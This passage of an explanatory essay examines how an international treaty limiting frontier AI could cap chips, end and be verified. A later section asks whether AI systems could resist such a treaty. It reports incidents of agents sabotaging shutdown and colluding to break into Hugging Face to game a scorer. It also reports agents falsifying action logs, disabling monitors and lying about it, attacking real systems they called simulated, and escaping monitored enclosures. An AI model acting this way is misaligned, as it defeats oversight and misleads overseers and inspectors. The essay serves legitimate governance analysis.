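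The MIRI draft would allow, but not require, its executive council to cap yearly production of AI chips at what is needed to replace old ones and expand modestly, so that no country could build up a large stock and then leave. Gan's model is a good argument for making a cap compulsory from the start. The cap should apply to the total stock rather than yearly production, because even constant production adds to the stock until old chips wear out as fast as new ones are made. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and a cap on new production wouldn't cover those chips.

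The burden would fall on everyone who uses AI, since the same chips run the models that the treaty permits. MIRI considered going further by scrapping both the chips and the factories. A country that wanted to break out of the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but MIRI did not think the extra time was clearly worth losing today's AI services.

A cap would also achieve little without research limits. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips would double every seven and a half months, not much slower than Gan's six. If chips and algorithms both improved at these rates, effective compute would double every three to three and a half months, close to the case in which the agreement ends at month 10.9. These estimates simplify by treating a better algorithm as exactly equivalent to more chips. A cap might also slow algorithmic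 progress, if *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* is right that developers need growing compute to discover improvements.

At the start, protecting the leader's methods would delay the follower more than slowing the growth of the follower's research capacity. Halving the diffusion of methods lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving that growth lengthens it only to 13.3. But secrecy conflicts with some plans for verification. Plan A would make research transparent so that each side could see what the other was doing, which could also help the follower catch up.

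### How an agreement should end

If an agreement can outlast its usefulness, its text should specify how governments can change or leave it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke writes that a treaty could include a relaxation condition, which raises the compute threshold once governments have met some requirement, or a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently.

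Past treaties mostly set rules for how one member can leave. The Washington Naval Treaty ran for about 14 years, after which any member could end it for everyone with two years' notice, without giving a reason. Several nuclear treaties let a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Each government judges this for itself, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Notice periods are often short, such as the three months set in the Biological Weapons Convention and New START.

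Finke looked for conditions for relaxing limits on AI that would track the real danger, and found a weakness in each. Governments could wait until AI systems had stopped causing harmful incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose. They could rely on a council of experts, but might not accept its judgement when it differed from their own. A fixed date is easy to check and has many precedents, but AI may still be unsafe when it arrives. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could also spend the final months preparing to race.

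Finke would impose the limits first and decide later how to lift them. The agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If governments still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The 1985 ozone convention also left the hard decisions for later, but it imposed no limits in the meantime. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to go without limits while governments negotiate.

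The evidence on bargaining delays suggests that a fixed term also makes an agreement easier to reach. But it favors any government that wants to resume development, since that government can refuse an extension. If the agreement doesn't cap chips, its expiry could be dangerous. At Gan's rate of growth, the world's compute would increase about a thousandfold in five years. Investors would be unlikely to pay for that many chips during a training ban, but even a small part of that growth would let developers restart with far more compute than they had when they stopped.

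Finke would let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is meant for a case where a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could be free of the limits before the outsider's data centre was ready. Of 86 agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent had notice periods of four months or less.

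The same clause would also let a member leave in order to race. The others would at least know at once, without relying on monitoring. But four months is shorter than the 6.89-month window in Gan's main example, and a government could make most of its preparations before giving notice. A longer notice period would protect members better from each other but leave them more exposed to outsiders.

If no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. That would remove the easiest legal way out, but it would also make joining a bigger commitment for a government that is unsure how dangerous AI is and expects to change its mind.

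## Whether compliance could be checked soon enough

A well-drafted exit clause is little help if members can't tell whether the others are complying. Gan's model treats monitoring as something governments can buy, and the schedules starting in January 2027 allow only about ten weeks between an agreement taking effect and the first inspections. Both assume that governments know how to inspect AI development. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as an example of a system that took decades to build, but its inspectors were at work less than seven months after the signing.

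### What was new in 1988

When Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987, the United States had no organisation to carry out the inspections. On 15 January 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create one, and the department founded it eleven days later. The treaty entered into force on 1 June. On 1 July the first American team inspected a missile base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus.

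By the end of August, American teams had carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, according to an official history published by the Federation of American Scientists. They were checking a list in which the Soviet Union had declared 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items and given their locations. The United States had declared 2,332 items. Each side also stationed a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

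Soviet consent was the newest part of the system. The United States presented its full verification scheme in March 1987, and by July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to inspections and data exchanges, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). The two governments negotiated the system, staffed it and put it to work within sixteen months of the US presentation.

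American officials preparing to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could build on earlier work. American satellites had photographed Soviet missile bases since the 1960s, so officials could tell whether the Soviet list was plausible. The two governments had argued about inspectors since the test ban talks of the 1950s. In 1986 an agreement signed in Stockholm gave European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada the right to inspect military exercises, and American officers first used it on Soviet territory in August 1987. The new inspection agency also recruited people the armed forces had already trained. Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes officers who had been military attachés, regional specialists or weapons experts, and sergeants who served as translators.

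Developing the satellites and settling the argument over inspectors took decades, but setting up the inspection service did not. The United States and China already have the satellites, and they could recruit engineers and interpreters in months. They have not yet agreed to admit each other's inspectors. The INF Treaty doesn't show how long such an agreement usually takes, because Soviet leaders resisted inspections for thirty years and then accepted them within about two years of Gorbachev taking office.

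The inspections also had two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, monitoring equipment took longer to deploy than inspectors did. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that American inspectors had completed 245 missions by June 1989, but that the complexity of some monitoring instruments had caused delays. An X-ray scanner for missiles leaving the Soviet plant did not enter service until 1990. Second, inspectors could check only the sites they knew about. In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had supplied missiles of a banned type to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them.

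START I was harder to inspect than the INF Treaty because it left thousands of weapons legal. Once the INF Treaty's deadlines had passed, any missile of a banned range was a violation. START I inspectors instead had to count the warheads on missiles that each side could keep. The host country could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them but not see how they were built. New START later gave every missile and bomber an identification number, and inspectors who arrived at short notice compared the numbers at a base with a shared database.

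People who design verification for AI want a system that, much as the START system did, keeps a register of permitted objects and checks them without exposing secrets. But the START system worked only while both governments kept admitting inspectors. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or an unauthorised data centre, and sort them by how much cooperation they need. Satellites need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, inspections need its approval, and some methods need rules about the hardware. Most plans focus on compute, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it.

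A register would list every advanced chip with its owner and location. Chipmakers would provide their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the chips each country declared. This would reveal chips that went missing between the factory and a declared data centre. Chipmakers already have the records, but no shared register exists.

Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips by finding the largest data centres and following customer records, according to Astral Codex Ten. That looks optimistic for China because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Many of these chips may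 sit in large data centres that inspectors could find. But if China declared 500,000 of them, American officials could not tell from sales records whether that was all of them or less than a third.

Servers at known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 300 kilometres of the server. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a country that extracted the key could make a device somewhere else answer in the chip's place. They think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

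Inspectors can count chips in the meantime. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, they visit each declared data centre, compare the chips with the register and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspections could start at once if governments granted access. Counting chips would not reveal what they were doing, and it could miss small sites. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several data centres, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones. Their example of a small-to-medium site has 5,000 chips.

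### Checking what the chips compute

The chips in a declared data centre could be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. One way to find out is for the operator to log every job. Inspectors would pick entries at random, run the same calculations on other machines and compare the results. If a share $f$ of the logged work is false, and inspectors re-run $n$ randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they miss the fraud is

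$$(1-f)^n$$

If 1 percent of the log's entries are false, 300 checks have only about a 5 percent chance of missing all of them. The operator must also show that its chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden run. The method needs little computing power, but whoever re-runs a job handles the company's code and data. The re-runs therefore need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart consider very hard to arrange.

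Governments could instead make training physically difficult. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange huge updates, while answering a question in text produces very little data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Slow connections would not stop training methods in which chips rarely exchange updates, or training inside one group. If 16 H100s need about two years to reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations, 128 need about three months. Slow connections could therefore hinder a frontier-scale run, but could not enforce a limit that low.

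Inspectors could also attach devices such as network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, and check whether that data matches the declared work. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, finds taps most practical between a data centre and the outside world, because far more data moves between the chips inside. In a more ambitious design, a secure processor beside each AI chip would compare the chip's memory with the declared job, and its sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

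Nobody has yet installed such a system to check an international agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from August 2026, describes an early step. Engineers have fitted racks of H100 servers with verification devices, and a government-funded "red team" controls the tests and publishes the results, including failures.

### Questioning staff and watching from outside

Devices on chips would not detect a better training method that someone worked out on a whiteboard, but interviews might. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including how a company develops its models and how many chips a factory makes.

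In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose "whole-lab inspection", a system built around this kind of access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies, where they could question employees and read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so inspectors would mainly need permission to read these records. The inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most compute and look for signs that AI systems were doing research on their own. AI could help them search the records, provided it did not interfere with the checks.

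Such inspectors could notice forbidden research long before it led to a large training run. They would miss a project at a site they didn't know about unless somebody talked, which can take a long time. Pasechnik's defection exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme more than fifteen years after the Soviet Union began expanding it. In future, fewer people may know about such a project. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, so inspectors may soon learn more from a company's records than from its staff.

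In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo sees other problems with auditors. If they visit once a month, a company can do what it likes between visits. A small group of officials might also fail to recognise that a supposedly harmless safety experiment was training something dangerous. Under Plan A, the logs of research data centres would instead be published continuously, so that rival companies and outside scientists could look for trouble too. Choussat and Khoja's inspectors would not leave a month-long gap, but they would still need enough expertise to understand what they saw.

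Intelligence agencies could look for anything a country had not declared. Satellites can find large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, while spies and intercepted messages may reveal what a building is for. These methods already exist and don't need the country's permission, but it is very hard to tell from outside what a chip is calculating. A country can also hide a good deal by choosing its site carefully. Plan A describes a scenario in which China builds a covert cluster underneath a hydroelectric power station.

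*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that intelligence and police agencies combine their own findings with supply records, electricity data, tip-offs and inspections of suspicious sites. The Washington think tank IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute on their own. These would be useful even without an agreement.

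### Estimates of time and cost

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

| Part of the system | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Could start at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
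| Whole-lab inspection | No new technology needed | Choussat and Khoja |
| Secure processor fitted beside existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Plan A's monitoring equipment | One to two years to prepare | Astral Codex Ten |
| Checks on rules for AI in data centres | Within a few years, with serious effort | *Verification for International AI Governance* |
| Taps on a data centre's outside connections | Under 0.01% of the cost of the data centre | Cankaya |
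| Taps on its internal connections | About 0.2–1.5% of that cost | Cankaya |

Plan A puts the initial cost of its equipment at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. Cankaya's figures imply that taps for a \$10 billion data centre would cost less than \$1 million on the outside connections and \$20 million to \$150 million inside, which a company that can afford the data centre can also afford.

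How long a verification system would take to build is less certain than what it would cost, because nobody has finished a complete one and most of the estimates come from people who want one. Scher and Thiergart published their figure of under two years in November 2024, assuming strong political backing. In August 2026 IFP was still recommending that the US government and AI companies set up a consortium to build prototypes, test equipment and a first fully verifiable data centre. New chip features would take longer, since a change to a chip's circuits usually takes more than two years to reach the market.

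Equipment need not delay an agreement if engineers start work on it when diplomats start negotiating. On the fast schedule, inspections begin around January 2029. Equipment ordered in January 2027 would be ready by then even if it took the full two years. If governments waited until they had signed, in January 2028, it might not arrive until January 2030.

### Hidden chips and unwelcome inspectors

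Anthropic says training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. It considers detecting a violation a lower standard than verifying compliance, but thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that "we can't verify".

Choussat and Khoja reply that the sceptics have set the wrong standard. The sceptics want equipment that reveals no secrets and that a government cannot defeat, even by extracting keys from chips or altering their data with lasers. Choussat and Khoja accept that such equipment is not ready, but they think a slowdown can begin without it if inspectors are allowed to check in person. Scher and Thiergart similarly found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of work, but that physical access could often take their place.

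Part of this disagreement depends on where the training run is hidden. Anthropic is right about what outsiders can see of a large data centre. Inspectors who could read the job records and question the staff would have a good chance of finding a forbidden run there, but a much lower chance of finding one on chips they did not know existed.

How much hidden chips matter depends on the agreement. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. If it hid 1.5 percent of them, the share that Plan A estimates might escape tracing, it would have the equivalent of 30,000 hidden H100s. These could reach MIRI's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in about nine hours, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in under six weeks. Tracing 98.5 percent of chips is therefore not enough to enforce such a low limit on a government determined to break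 it.

Plan A can tolerate a hidden cluster because it doesn't depend on such a low limit. By the plan's calculations, the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage while the monitored projects kept advancing. Kokotajlo adds that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the main companies could do it in months, so the danger without an agreement would be even greater. That is a good reason to want an agreement, but it does little to reassure a country that has stopped its own research and is relying on the agreement to stop everyone else's. The calculation is also shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

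The rest of the dispute is mostly about how much intrusion governments would accept. Much of the equipment in development is meant to let a country prove that it is complying while revealing as little else as possible. A government that let foreign engineers read everything would not need much of this equipment. Someone who says verification is impossible today may mean that no method would work, or that none would work on terms their government could accept.

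Choussat and Khoja argue that the intrusion would do less harm than it seems, because AI companies already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company message boards, and foreign spies can bribe them or break into their computers. They are probably right about many individual discoveries. But a resident inspector would have legal, daily access to nearly everything, which is more than a spy could expect to find. What inspectors learned could also help a follower catch up, as Plan A's openness might.

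Inspections could expose national security information as well as trade secrets. A Chinese inspector who could read Anthropic's internal messages might learn about its reported work for the National Security Agency, or about weaknesses its models had found in software that governments use. Coe and Vaynman warn about this kind of exposure. Inspections also raise a legal problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an American company can refuse an inspection until the government obtains a warrant, and AI companies would probably expect at least the same protection.

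Governments could limit inspectors' access, as they did in 1987. They might let inspectors examine only the largest computing jobs, or keep military work in separate data centres with connections too slow for practical training. Each exemption would make the agreement easier to sign but would also create an opportunity to cheat.

MIRI's draft would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and rely more on tamper-resistant devices as engineers finished them. That way, checks could begin within months, as they did in 1988. But both governments would have to accept the most intrusive inspections at the start, when they trust each other least.

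## Whether AI systems could resist an agreement

Choussat and Khoja would let AI help inspectors search a company's records, provided the AI did not interfere with the checks. No earlier arms treaty needed this condition. AI systems now write much of the material inspectors would read, and the treaty would limit some of those systems. If these systems acted against the limits, the treaty could fail even if both governments were honest and the monitoring equipment worked.

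### Lobbying, evasion and resistance

AI systems resist an agreement when they act, without human instruction, in ways that make it harder to set, check or enforce limits on them. Two older problems can look similar, but people are responsible for both.

For now, lobbying by companies and states that profit from AI is probably a much bigger obstacle to a treaty than anything AI systems do on their own. Earlier technologies had similar defenders. In 1963 the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, urged the US Senate to reject the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and American chemical companies accepted international limits on CFCs only when it suited their business. AI companies have more money at stake and good access to the American government. President Trump has urged the industry to police itself, on the advice of executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according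 to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than \$100 million to oppose candidates they think would hold AI back. Anthropic, however, says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI.

The other is evasion, in which people use AI to get round a treaty. A government could have its models search the text for loopholes, look for ways to train with fewer chips, or write false records for inspectors. Iraq hid a nuclear programme without such help, but AI could make governments less dependent on people to carry out the cheating. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on how AI agents could help states keep their promises, points out that an AI agent is less likely than an official to refuse an illegal order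 or leak it to the press, and has little reason to fear sanctions or prosecution. It cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

The line between evasion and resistance is not always clear. *Treaty-Following AI* describes "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their government but not to the law. A henchman might break a treaty without being asked because it judged that this would help its government. If the treaty limited AI, this would count as resistance. Other governments would find it hard to tell whether the henchman had been ordered to break the treaty and might assume that it had, so a government that meant to comply could struggle to prove it.

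Nuclear weapons and CFCs could not resist the treaties that limited them, but AI systems might be able to. Suppose the refrigerant under negotiation in Montreal in 1987 could argue its own case and hide its own stocks. It drafts briefing papers for half the delegations and keeps the inventory at the factories. After the treaty takes effect, some of it disappears from the books, though nobody at the factory gave the order. Trade penalties would work less well, because they put pressure on governments and companies, which might not know what was happening. But inspectors could still weigh the tanks that held the refrigerant, and it might not want to hide in the first place.

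### The argument in four premises

The argument that AI systems would defeat a treaty needs four premises:

1. AI systems have aims that limits on AI would frustrate.
2. They can recognise this.
3. They can act on it without instructions.
4. Their actions would stop governments from concluding, checking or enforcing the treaty.

An "aim" here is just whatever a system's behaviour consistently works towards, such as finishing a task. The premise says nothing about feelings.

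The usual argument for the first premise is that a system can do more towards almost any goal if it keeps running and has plenty of computing power. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. The instructions in those runs did not tell it to allow the shutdown, and Palisade Research says such models interfered so that they could finish the problems.

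A ban on training new models wouldn't interrupt a task in this way. MIRI's draft lets people keep using most existing systems, so a model with no aims beyond its current work would lose little. The ban might even serve a model's longer-term aims, since without it a more capable successor with different aims could replace the model. Limits on running models, or on using them for AI research, would interfere with many more tasks. The first premise is therefore more plausible for treaties that include such limits than for those that only ban training.

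The second premise is easier to accept, because a model that can summarise a treaty can also work out which activities the treaty would stop. The third and fourth need more evidence. A system that can break a rule may still be unable to defeat a treaty, since treaties can survive a good deal of rule-breaking, as the Montreal Protocol has survived decades of smuggling. To defeat a limit on frontier AI, systems would have to hide something as large as a training run, or prevent governments from responding if they found it.

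A weaker version of the argument doesn't need the first two premises. An agent with no view about treaties or oversight might remove a monitoring program because the program slows down a job, and the inspectors would still lose their data. OpenAI's experience with models that work on one task for a long time makes this version credible. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the persistence that helps such models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

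### Negotiation, checking and enforcement

During negotiations, AI systems could hinder a treaty mainly through their advice. Officials can ask them to summarise reports, draft positions and judge whether inspections would work. A system that regularly exaggerated the difficulty of verification could make a government more reluctant to agree without anyone noticing. If several delegations used the same model, they would all receive the same exaggerated advice.

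But the main incident reports of 2026 show no sign that this has happened. Governments also have human advisers, and a delegation that distrusted its AI could do the sensitive work without it, as every delegation did until recently. It would have less control over what AI systems told voters at home. Even so, resistance seems hardest to carry through during negotiation, because people can read an argument and reject it.

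Checking is more exposed. A company's AI systems may write the logs that inspectors read, and the inspectors may use AI to decide which entries look suspicious. When inspectors re-run $n$ random entries from a data centre's log, of which a share $f$ is false, they miss the fraud with probability $(1-f)^n$. But if an AI system compares the results, and has a chance $q$ of concealing any fraud it finds, that probability becomes

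$$q+(1-q)(1-f)^n$$

With $q$ at 10 percent, the chance of a miss in the earlier example of 300 checks rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent, and more checks cannot bring it below 10 percent. Inspectors would do better to add a second checker that does not share the first one's faults, such as a different model or engineers using ordinary software.

AI systems could try to delay enforcement, which begins once governments know about a violation, by keeping copies of a model on computers that nobody had connected with the project. A hidden copy inside a developer's own network would be more dangerous, because it could tamper with the systems meant to find it and influence the training of later models. Governments might also hesitate to switch off systems that their own ministries and armed forces relied on. This hesitation would reflect dependence on AI rather than resistance by it, but it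 would make resistance more likely to succeed.

### Motive in the incidents of 2026

No treaty on frontier AI exists, so evidence about whether AI systems could resist one has to come from how they treat other restrictions. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before it investigated the best-known one.

That incident began in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company had meant to isolate its agents from each other, but they found a way to communicate, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They were trying to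 get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

METR found that agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their instructions. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Agents may therefore cooperate against a restriction even when each has little to gain. This matters for a treaty because a single misbehaving system would be much easier to contain than hundreds working together.

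Agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined. The cases METR noticed were small and obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary of the investigation that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is good evidence against a plot to escape human control. But a human inspector might have to rely on the same records, and a false entry would mislead the inspector even if it was meant to fool the scorer.

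The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents gives a different reason to be careful about inferring motives. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It now says it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

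In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear evidence that they were real. Researchers then replayed the episode with stronger evidence of reality. The model was more willing to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. It also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

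A model that reasons its way to a false conclusion can lead its monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. A treaty inspector who relied on an AI system's explanation of its actions could be misled in the same way.

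The incidents OpenAI disclosed in October come closest to resistance to oversight. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two of them. In one, an agent was told not to send messages while searching the company's chat system, and took this as a reason to turn off alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent removed a monitor to make a program match the one it was copying, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. CNA reports that OpenAI also saw several agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

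OpenAI suggests that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation. It is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. It would be useful to compare how often agents remove monitors with how often they remove other components that are equally in the way. If the rates were the same, carelessness would explain most of the behaviour. If agents removed monitors much more often, the case for the first premise would be considerably stronger.

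*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Without writing down its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). Monitors cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. The research covers what models are able to do and provides little evidence about their goals.

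The institute also told models to try to escape simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest enclosure, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure leaves out refusals, which made up 64 percent of this model's runs. If it refused as often in the weakest enclosure as elsewhere, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the institute gives no figures for how often models do any of this in ordinary use.

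None of these sources reports an AI system opposing a treaty or limits on AI as such. Their evidence supports the weaker version of the argument, in which systems damage oversight while pursuing something else. The evidence for the third premise is also stronger than it was a year ago, since models are clearly getting better at evading checks. Some caution is needed before either accepting or dismissing the argument, because Anthropic has already had to revise its explanation of the models' motives, and OpenAI doesn't have one.

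### Chips and power

Supporters of a treaty can reply that limits on chips and electricity do not require an AI system's cooperation. Inspectors can count chips and read power meters, much as the inspector in the refrigerant example can weigh the gas. A factory can refuse to sell chips to a country, and if people discover a forbidden training run, they can cut off its electricity.

People now do much of the work of checking compliance through software. A chip register is a database, cameras send their pictures over a network, and a government may use AI to compare declarations with sales records. An AI system that could alter these records, pictures or comparisons could mislead inspectors without confronting them. Governments could prevent most of this tampering by keeping the essential checks simple, with meters that are not connected to any network, separate copies of the register, and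 people who visit the sites.

A harder objection to answer is that inspectors may not know which building to cut the power to. A finished model needs far fewer chips to run than it needed for training, and some of the world's chips will not be on any inspector's list. The model may also run on computers that don't belong to whoever trained it. METR reports that the July agents gained access to computing capacity that a customer had rented from a cloud company.

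An AI system would find a limit on training much harder to evade than limits on how people or AI systems use existing models. Without human help, it would have great difficulty hiding a frontier training run from inspectors on site. A few copies of an existing model would be much easier to hide, and they might do research that later made it possible to reach frontier capabilities with a smaller training run.

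### Resistance as a deadline

Resistance also depends on capability. The AI systems of 2026 have escaped badly configured tests and disabled some monitors, but their developers found out and published reports. A treaty concluded now would face much weaker opposition from AI systems than one concluded after they had surpassed human experts, and it would help keep them from reaching that point. On this view, the possibility of resistance is a reason to act early and doesn't show that a treaty is impossible.

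In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also calls for urgent international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI systems. He relies on AISI research on the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete on its own. AISI had found that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months.

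The objector can accept all of this and say that it makes the timing problem worse. The available time, $a$ in the earlier inequality, would run out when AI systems became able to defeat the checks. That could happen before AI becomes superhuman, so $a$ might be shorter than forecasts of superhuman AI suggest.

An early agreement would also leave in place the models companies had already built, including some that outsiders had never tested. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was for internal research only, and even METR's investigators could not query it.

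More capable models do not always behave worse, however. Anthropic recreated the most serious of its incidents as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. If the improvement is real, developers can make models less willing to break rules even as the models become better at breaking them. A treaty that slowed the growth of capability would give developers more time to do this.

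### Agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes using AI agents to enforce agreements. Developers would build an agent to carry out its government's instructions except where doing so would break a particular treaty. This extends an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and others for agents that obey domestic law. Two governments could write a treaty with such agents in mind and agree how the agents should interpret it, either under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention or under special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes.

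If AI agents reliably refused to help violate an agreement, governments could accept less intrusive inspections and would worry less about what the other side might order its agents to do. A leading country could also promise to share the benefits of AI in a way that would be hard to reverse. The proposal becomes more useful as AI does more of the work. Anthropic's models already write most of its new code, and a company in that position whose agents refused to help with a forbidden training run would have to go back to doing much of the programming by hand.

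The obvious objection is that the proposal assumes a solution to the problem it is meant to solve. An agent that reliably obeyed a treaty would not resist it, but nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably obey anything, and *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges the difficulty. The October incidents are a bad sign for this approach. In both, the agent considered a safeguard and then read a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. A treaty is much longer and vaguer than an instruction about chat messages, so an agent that reads selectively would find more in it to use this way.

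Governments would also have to know which agents the other side was really using. A state could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and run a copy without the restriction elsewhere. To rule this out, inspectors would need to check what software was running on a country's computers, which is already one of the hardest parts of verification. The article concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves aside private companies' agents for now. But private companies build the frontier systems, so their agents would also have to follow an AI treaty before it could do much about training.

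The proposal would be easier to use inside data centres that both governments already inspect. Engineers from both governments could test the same agent before it started work and confirm that the operator had not replaced it. A refusal would then give inspectors an extra warning, though they would still have to count the chips themselves.

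## What political acceleration would require

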